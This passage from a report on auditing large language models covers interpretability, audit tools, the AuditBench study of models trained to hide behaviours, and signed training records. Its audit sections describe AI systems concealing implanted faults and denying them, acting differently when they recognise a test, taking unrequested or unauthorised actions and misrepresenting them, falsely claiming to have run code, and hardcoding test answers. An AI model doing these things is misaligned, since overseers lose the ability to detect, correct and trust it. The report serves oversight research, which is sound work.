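Most of these possible connections probably do nothing of interest. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that about 17–19% of the heads in several small models do a recognisable specialised job, and that this share stays the same as the models grow. If the same share held for the 80-layer model, an auditor could concentrate on about 400,000 pairs, compared with about 300 in the 12-layer model. But the study classified only the heads that its method ranked highest, about 21% of those in each model, so the share could not have exceeded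 that. The largest model in the comparison had 410 million parameters.

### Circuits that shrink to a few heads

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested whether circuits spread over more attention heads in larger models. The experiments used three models each from the open Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and three tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence with two names, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh switched off heads one by one, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%.

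| Model and parameters | Heads removed: naming the recipient | Heads removed: repeated sequence | Heads removed: recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The paper gives two different figures for fact recall in the smallest Qwen model. Even so, the gap between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. The fact-recall column covers only questions that all three models in a family could answer. When each Pythia model was instead tested on every question it could answer, the number of heads fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as model size increased.

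Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory by making several heads share some of their weights. In the largest Qwen model, 28 heads share four sets of these weights. This may partly explain the low counts, since switching off one shared set disrupts seven heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both recipients and facts, so it may do general preparation of the text that many tasks need. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, and Venkatesh accepts that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without the shared weights. Nobody has shown that circuits for other behaviors, such as deception, would be as compact.

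### What sparse autoencoders recover

If features are overlapping directions, an auditor needs a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

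Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, so most entries of $f$ are zero for any given token. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. This brings back part of the sampling problem, because a feature that responds only to an attacker's password will have no informative examples in an ordinary collection of text.

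Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. If 100 features are active on each token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens yields 100,000 activations at a single layer. Many of them are about grammar or particular words. To shorten the list, they averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before applying the autoencoder. In one test, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, while the strongest ordinary ones were about digits and arithmetic. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But averaging loses detail, since the judge could pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the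 time with the averaged features, against 95% with the ordinary ones.

Sparse autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Researchers can judge how much this matters by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the model and measuring how well it still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A small rise in the loss can correspond to such a large setback because the last small improvements in loss require the most computation.

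That estimate is old, but the problem has persisted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the approximation error as significant, with "no signs of going away". No single percentage measures how much of a large model remains unexplained, because the figure depends on whether one counts features, reconstruction error or lost performance. Any sizeable remainder is a problem for an auditor, since the dangerous mechanism could be in it.

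### Tracing a circuit for one prompt

Sparse features show what a model represents, and circuit tracing tries to show how one feature leads to the next. Researchers first train a transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. They replace the neurons with the transcoder's sparse features, run the model on one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final answer. They then drop the weak links to get an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from the prompt to the answer. They can test the graph by switching off a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

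The graph includes error terms for whatever the transcoder misses. The usual version also takes as given which earlier words each attention head attended to, so it does not explain why the head attended to them. Each graph covers a single prompt, so even if an auditor traces 500 prompts, the explanations may not apply to the next one.

Size makes the later steps harder. Venkatesh cites a 2023 test on a 70-billion-parameter model in which the standard techniques still located the relevant parts, but the researchers only partly understood what those parts represented. Nanda and colleagues add that switching off one part often gives a misleading result, because other parts compensate. They also point out that models now reason at length and call other software, so a single decision may involve thousands of tokens, each with its own graph.

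### Going back to individual neurons

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses only some groups of its neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another model in the family, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main role, though this figure depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored. Cammarata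 reports similar results for other models, some with trillions of parameters.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually still meant changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

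If neurons are legible, the work of an audit depends partly on how many of them an auditor has to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when each model's loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (those that don't use a mixture of experts), by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1. In all four families, it rose more slowly than the number of parameters. For example, the largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs about 20 times as many neurons per token.

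So a larger model gives an auditor more to read on every token, even if each neuron is as clear as before. The 2.9% figure is also an average over ordinary text, so a mechanism that only one password activates would barely affect it. Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem. Their agents used a neuron's description to write texts that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An auditor could use this method to find unusual inputs that no sample contains. But the description itself comes from observed behaviour, and one of the older objections to neurons that Shone and Dunlap list is that explanations change with the dataset. A critic writing as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether the neuron results carry over to models with unpublished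 designs.

### Easy to read, hard to steer

An auditor who already knows what property to look for can use a much simpler tool called a probe, which is a weighted sum of activations trained on labelled examples to detect that property. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested probes on Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight checkpoints of each. At every size and checkpoint, the probe ranked an example with the property above one without it at least 99% of the time, so size made no difference by this measure.

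To test whether the models used the information the probes had found, Xun then added the probe's direction to the model's activations, measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed, and compared this with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than a random vector. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse.

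The measurement became less precise in larger models. The typical effect of a random push, which sets the noise level, rose with each increase in model size, from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The largest effect that Xun recorded anywhere was 0.016, which is below the noise level of the two largest models. A result of "no effect" is therefore less informative for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the smallest. The cause is unclear, but larger models may spread their scores for possible answers more widely, which would make every effect look bigger, including the effects of random pushes.

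Xun used simple tasks and one basic steering method, so the failures do not show that large models generally resist steering. Nanda and colleagues describe a case where steering worked on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

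Xun also hashed every checkpoint before using it, and so discovered a faulty public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model in which checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights.

### Partial readings in place of a complete account

The two best-known industry teams in the field have stopped making a full explanation of models their main goal. Nanda and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change in December 2025, writing that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, though they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult,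 while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

One reason for the change is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into words. The researchers train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Both copies are rewarded more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions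 showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this with other methods.

The reward depends only on the match, so training doesn't directly require a description to be true. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models the researchers measured. The method also needs more compute for larger models, because both copies are as large as the original. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) needs less compute because it reads out the concepts at each layer with a single matrix, but it too gives only a partial view.

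Anthropic already uses translation tools as a basis for monitors on its deployed models, but its team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also translate activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input, so an auditor looking for an unknown password still has to decide which inputs to try.

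## Methods for auditing a finished model, and how well they work

An auditor of a finished model can give it a fixed list of tests, have another AI model question it, or change how it runs and look for differences. Researchers measure how well these methods work by training models to have a known fault and counting how often an auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. Its AI auditor found the fault in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool.

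### Fixed tests and simulated conversations

A fixed test set consists of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. It produces a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely. Every model gets the same prompts, so auditors can compare models. But a test set becomes less useful once models pass nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of the company's older safety tests as "relatively saturated" in this sense. OpenAI replaced them with difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because existing models handled them badly. The failure rate on such a set helps auditors compare models, but it does not predict how often ordinary users will see a failure.

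A developer can also train on prompts that resemble those in the test. OpenAI took half the prompts in its test of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, to check whether better scores carried over to new attacks. In a harder version, the attacker adapts to the model's answers and tries again, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. This is much stricter than averaging over single attempts, because a model that resists 99% of them would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

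Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, replaces the fixed prompts with simulated conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to test, such as the model finding evidence of fraud while working in a company's accounts department. One language model, the interviewer (which Petri calls the auditor), plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the tested model calls. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests.

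Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, two interviewers and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores for each tested model. An average score means little by itself because it depends on how many seeds give the model a chance to misbehave, so differences between models are more informative. Grok 4, for instance, stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic's audits of its own models are larger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 investigations per model, from roughly 2,100 seeds.

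The scores also depend on the interviewer. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving Petri's interviewers different resources, such as a codebase, could change how badly the tested model appeared to behave. A Petri score therefore describes a model as tested with particular seeds and a particular interviewer. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will see its results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

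### Getting a model out of its usual role

Developers train chat models to answer as an assistant, and a model may have learned to hide something only when playing that role. Some auditing tools therefore change the role or the format of the text.

With prefilling, the auditor supplies both a prompt and the first words of the answer. If the answer starts with "My secret goal is to", the model has to continue from there. To sample in the user's voice, the auditor ends the input with the marker that opens a user turn, and the model generates a likely user message. A model trained on conversations with a particular group of users may then write as one of them. For raw text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and gives the model the start of a document to continue. These tools count as black-box because they return ordinary text, but they need more control over the input than a chat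 window offers.

White-box tools work on the model's activations. One such tool, steering, adds a fixed vector to these activations while the model writes. Sheshadri and colleagues made an "honesty" vector by subtracting the activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one. Their tool returned the steered answer next to the normal one.

Activation readers describe a model's activations on a set of prompts without changing its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to a middle layer to show what the model would have written had it stopped there. An activation oracle is a second language model that describes the activations in sentences.

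### Fifty-six models with something to hide

To compare these tools, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some behaviours appear only in narrow circumstances. One version, for example, gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

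The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which people noticed the behaviour in PRISM-4, so it learned the behaviour from descriptions.

Many of these models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated questioner to collect confessions and another model to rewrite the answers without the admissions. They then trained each model again with one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also trains it to avoid the original confessions, and it suppressed confession more strongly. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of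 implanting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

The auditor in these experiments was an investigator agent, a language model with tools and instructions to find out what is wrong with another model. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target until the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model, which had been given the answer, judged any of the ten guesses correct. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

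| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, the user's voice or raw text completion, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The user's voice, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the target and returns every answer to the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call these versions "scaffolded" tools.

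Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right. The differences in success rate between tools are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Success rates also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. The four groups of targets are the same size, so the overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. Much of the tool's success is probably due to how the researchers made the targets. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may simply write another one when completing raw text.

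White-box tools helped only on document-trained models with SFT, where the success rate averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On conversation-trained models with SFT, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On the KTO models, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from conversations and were then trained with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on these targets than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

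Petri's summaries lowered the overall detection rate, but they helped with some behaviours that chat tends to miss. The investigator detected a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, detections fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the summaries. The experiment used Petri's default seeds, many of which set up opportunities for serious sabotage and are barely relevant to most of the 14 behaviours.

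Sheshadri and colleagues also made 14-billion-parameter versions of the targets from the open model Qwen 3, and confirmed that these versions show the hidden behaviours and rarely confess to them. AuditBench does not report how well investigators did on these versions, so it does not show whether a 70-billion-parameter model is harder to audit than a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

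Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several causes.

The investigator often hardly used the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. With prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixes this by trying many unusual inputs without being asked.

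Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it followed up suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions.

The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right guess. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that contains the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a target that became more and more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the investigator mistook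 this for flattery.

The investigator succeeded far more often when a clue led it to the right questions. One target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance raised that to 8 runs, and activation oracles to 14. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. But when that model wrote in the user's voice, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

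A stronger investigator would probably use its tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these success rates may understate what an investigator can do now.

### Implanted faults and natural ones

AuditBench clearly shows that a tool's success on one kind of target is a poor guide to its success on another. It is weaker evidence about faults that arise by accident during ordinary training. Implanted faults may be easier to find than faults with more diffuse causes, because earlier work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues shows that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly legible part of a model. Implanted faults may also be harder to find, because the researchers trained their targets to deny them, and a model with an accidental fault may have had no such training.

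AuditBench's main results all come from versions of a single 70-billion-parameter model. None of the benchmark's 14 behaviours depends on an exact password, so it does not test the case where sampling is weakest.

Implanting a fault can also introduce others. An automated check found that many KTO models sometimes wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. The cause was a mistake in the training data that affected an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

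### Fine-tuning as a probe

All the tools in AuditBench depend on finding a prompt or an activation that reveals the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look instead at how easily a model learns a behaviour. If a model already behaves in some way in a few situations, a little training should make it behave that way everywhere, while a model without the behaviour should need more.

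The auditor first collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, then trains the model on them for about 100 steps, updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. This restriction is essential because almost any model picks up the behaviour if all the weights can change, and none does if too few can. The most useful values of $p$ were usually between 3% and 25%.

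A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour shows after training. Kane and colleagues divide this score, $e_p$, by the score after training without the restriction, $e_1$:

$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

For example, if a model scores 32 with 5% of the weights and 50 with all of them, $R$ is 0.64. To interpret $R$, the auditor needs to compare it with the value for a model thought not to have the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model.

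In the first test, five 8-billion-parameter models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers in their plans. Ten black-box attacks, including prefilling, failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. After training on 450 examples with 5% of the weights, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

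The method also distinguished seven of the 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. In this test, the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples contained dismissals of internal safety checks and arguments for releasing new systems rapidly. But the researchers chose these seven models because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the result may not hold for models whose behaviour is subtler.

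They then studied faults that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but the difference could also arise because a false claim about running code looks much like a normal answer, whereas safety training may make a model slow to learn to recommend drugs.

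Comparing models avoids this problem, because each model trains on the same examples. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. When training was restricted to 15–25% of its weights, it showed about as much distress as after unrestricted training. Under the same restriction, two models of similar size from other developers showed less distress than they did after unrestricted training.

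Limited-parameter fine-tuning has an advantage over sampling because it does not need the trigger. It does not reveal the trigger either, so an auditor could report that a model seems to have a behaviour but not when it will appear. The auditor must also suspect the behaviour beforehand and have permission to fine-tune the model. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, and an auditor would need both rates before relying on it.

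### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because access to the weights makes it easier to search for failures. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most increase the chance of a bad output, instead of trying changes blindly. The auditor can also use a latent-space attack, which alters the model's activations directly. If no modest change to the activations makes the model misbehave, that is better evidence of safety than if a long list of prompts fails to do so. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers were still developing this technique.

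White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. The paper's example is a model that may pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. Such a result is probably rare, given that Xun's probes easily detected their target properties at every model size.

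Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejected the paper's criticisms of black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil thinks an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out where and why. An auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain by finding problems they could fix. Casper and colleagues object that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, but O'Neil replies that real audits use all the available records of how a system has treated actual people. She thinks an auditor has no reason to care about a system's internal reasoning if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

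This is persuasive for the systems O'Neil has in mind, such as a health-care algorithm that may treat Black patients worse than others. An auditor can measure that harm well by averaging over many recorded decisions, without seeing inside the system. It is less persuasive for a new language model, which has no records of real use before release. Even after release, the records may never include the phrase that triggers a back door. Looking inside can also help establish *whether* something is wrong. In AuditBench, the investigator saw features about AI governance and so asked the questions that exposed the bias against regulation. The final evidence came from the target's ordinary answers.

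Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as a minimum, mainly for practical reasons, with more access where the claim under audit requires it. Black-box tests cost less than the alternatives and do not expose trade secrets. An auditor can run them before release, on situations that have not yet come up, and can reuse them after the developer changes its training methods. Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need full access to the training pipeline, because an audit tailored to every detail of every system would not scale.

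Experiments from 2026 support parts of both positions. The three best tools in AuditBench do not examine the weights, which favours O'Neil's view, although they require a kind of control over the input that a developer may not offer. But limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished between models that ten black-box attacks had failed to separate. The case for deeper access is strong when a behaviour has a narrow trigger.

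### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour are only useful if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Many models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the best probe for each model ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size. If this continues, larger models will be harder to audit for a reason unrelated to the number of inputs or weights.

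It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to misbehave in some tests once Anthropic's researchers had suppressed its recognition of them. But *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 experiment in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes how a model could recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the way to score well is to follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

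Auditors can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant recognition of tests, which it did not always put into words. For Mythos 5.1, the company had an investigator agent review transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, using a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. In one transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and repeatedly pointed the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the translated activations described the conversation as synthetic and under evaluation.

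The same review found cases where the model seemed to believe a situation was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. So a model that recognises a test does not always behave better, and its failure in such a test doesn't necessarily predict what it would do in a situation it believed to be real.

One response to models recognizing tests is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic added a filter to Petri that has the interviewer rewrite implausible messages, and also revised the seeds. Together, these changes reduced recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where the model said it was being tested. Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most models. The changes also made some opportunities to misbehave so inconspicuous that the tested models missed them.

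In another study from 2026, Anthropic gave Petri's interviewer real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The researchers measured realism by showing a model one simulated transcript and one real one and asking which was real. A perfect simulation would be picked half the time. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the share of simulated transcripts picked as real rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

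In January 2026, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Ivanov, citing the model's system card, notes that Apollo could not properly assess whether the model was aligned, and gave the model's strong recognition of tests as one reason.

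## Signed records of a training run, and who vouches for them

Records of a training run give an auditor evidence about whether the developer made the model as declared. This evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves when questioned. A model that recognises a test may change its answers, but it cannot change a log that the training program wrote months earlier. Auditors can trust the records only as far as they trust the person, program or chip that wrote them.

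### What the record should contain

A good record includes more than a list of datasets and settings, so that an auditor can repeat part of the run and compare the result with what the developer wrote down.

| Item | What the developer stores | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A hash of every file and a Merkle root over all of them | Any sign that the developer swapped files later |
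| Data order | The examples in each batch | The ability to repeat a step, since each update depends on its batch |
| Code | The exact version of the training program | The rule that turned gradients into updates |
| Software environment | Versions of libraries and drivers, and the type of chip | An explanation for small differences in the arithmetic |
| Settings and seeds | Batch size, learning rates, random seeds | The starting weights and the shuffling |
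| Checkpoints | Saved states and their hashes | Any starting point other than the first step |
| Evaluations | Test results and the version of each test | What the developer knew at release |
| Approvals | Who authorised the data, the run and the release, and on what conditions | Anyone to hold responsible |

Most of the technical items also appear in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. The approvals come from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which points out that engineers' logging tools often omit who approved a change and why. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to work out which version was answering customers that day, which prompt template it used and who approved the rollout. In many companies, this information is scattered across experiment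 trackers, configuration files and email threads.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash chain links the entries of a record so that nobody can quietly edit one of them. Each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\ \text{entry}_t)$$

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 12, the entries 5, 8 and 3 give the hashes 89, 31 and 20. If the developer later changes the first entry from 5 to 6, the hashes become 90, 38 and 69. Every hash from the altered entry onwards is different, so an auditor who kept only the final hash, 20, can tell that the record has changed.

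In the toy version, the developer can easily hide the change by also changing the second entry from 8 to 1, which returns the chain to 31 and then 20. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that repairs the chain like this.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a hash chain to link a model's training data to its finished weights. The chain starts from a commitment to the initial weights. Each entry after that holds the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, some test scores and a commitment to the updated weights. An auditor recomputes the Merkle root from the document IDs, recomputes the chain, and compares the first and last weights with the ones the developer claims. The auditor then checks whether the reported results contradict the entries.

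The Merkle tree in this design covers the documents' IDs but not their text. Unless the IDs are hashes of the text, a developer could rewrite a document without changing its ID or the tree's root.

A chain also protects nothing while the developer holds the only copy. The developer could edit the first entry, recompute all the later hashes and present a new chain that looks valid. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a recent hash. Xu and colleagues suggest publishing it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can rewrite, and Ojewale and colleagues mention timestamping services. Sending the latest hash to the auditor every day would also work. Each method protects only the entries written before the developer shared the hash.

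Even a perfectly kept chain shows only that nobody altered the entries later, not that they were true when written. If a developer trains on an undeclared batch between steps 500 and 501 and logs nothing, the chain will pass every check. Xu and colleagues state that their ledger establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the training was correct. To catch the missing batch, an auditor would need to replay that part of the run or have an independent witness to it.

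### Records that the developer writes and signs

The simplest option is for the developer to vouch for the records with a digital signature. The developer signs a statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* applies two tools built for software to AI models. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about each step in producing software, and Sigstore is a system for signing them. Each statement includes the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can attach a clean history to a different model. Before an organisation uses a model, an automated gate checks the statements and allows, blocks or quarantines the model. For example, if someone downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened, the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The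 paper describes how to measure the delay these checks cause but reports no measurements.

The auditor still has to trust the developer to sign true statements. A signature does make lying riskier, because the developer cannot deny having made the statement if a former employee or a replay later exposes the lie.

Ojewale and colleagues extend the record to the whole organisation. Their software adds entries automatically during training and deployment, and staff enter approvals and exceptions by hand in the same hash chain. A company could also require that an approval appear in the chain before any entry that puts a high-risk model into service. If several companies contribute to one product, each can publish signed references to its entries without revealing what the entries contain. The researchers call the overhead "modest" but give no figures. They also caution that a trail shows the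 order of events but does not establish that one caused another.

Other designs record far more detail. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, which logs what happens to each training example. It collects the logs in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain. In one demonstration, the researchers look up a participant in a brain-imaging study and find out whether that person's scan was used for training or testing, and the last pass over the data that included it.

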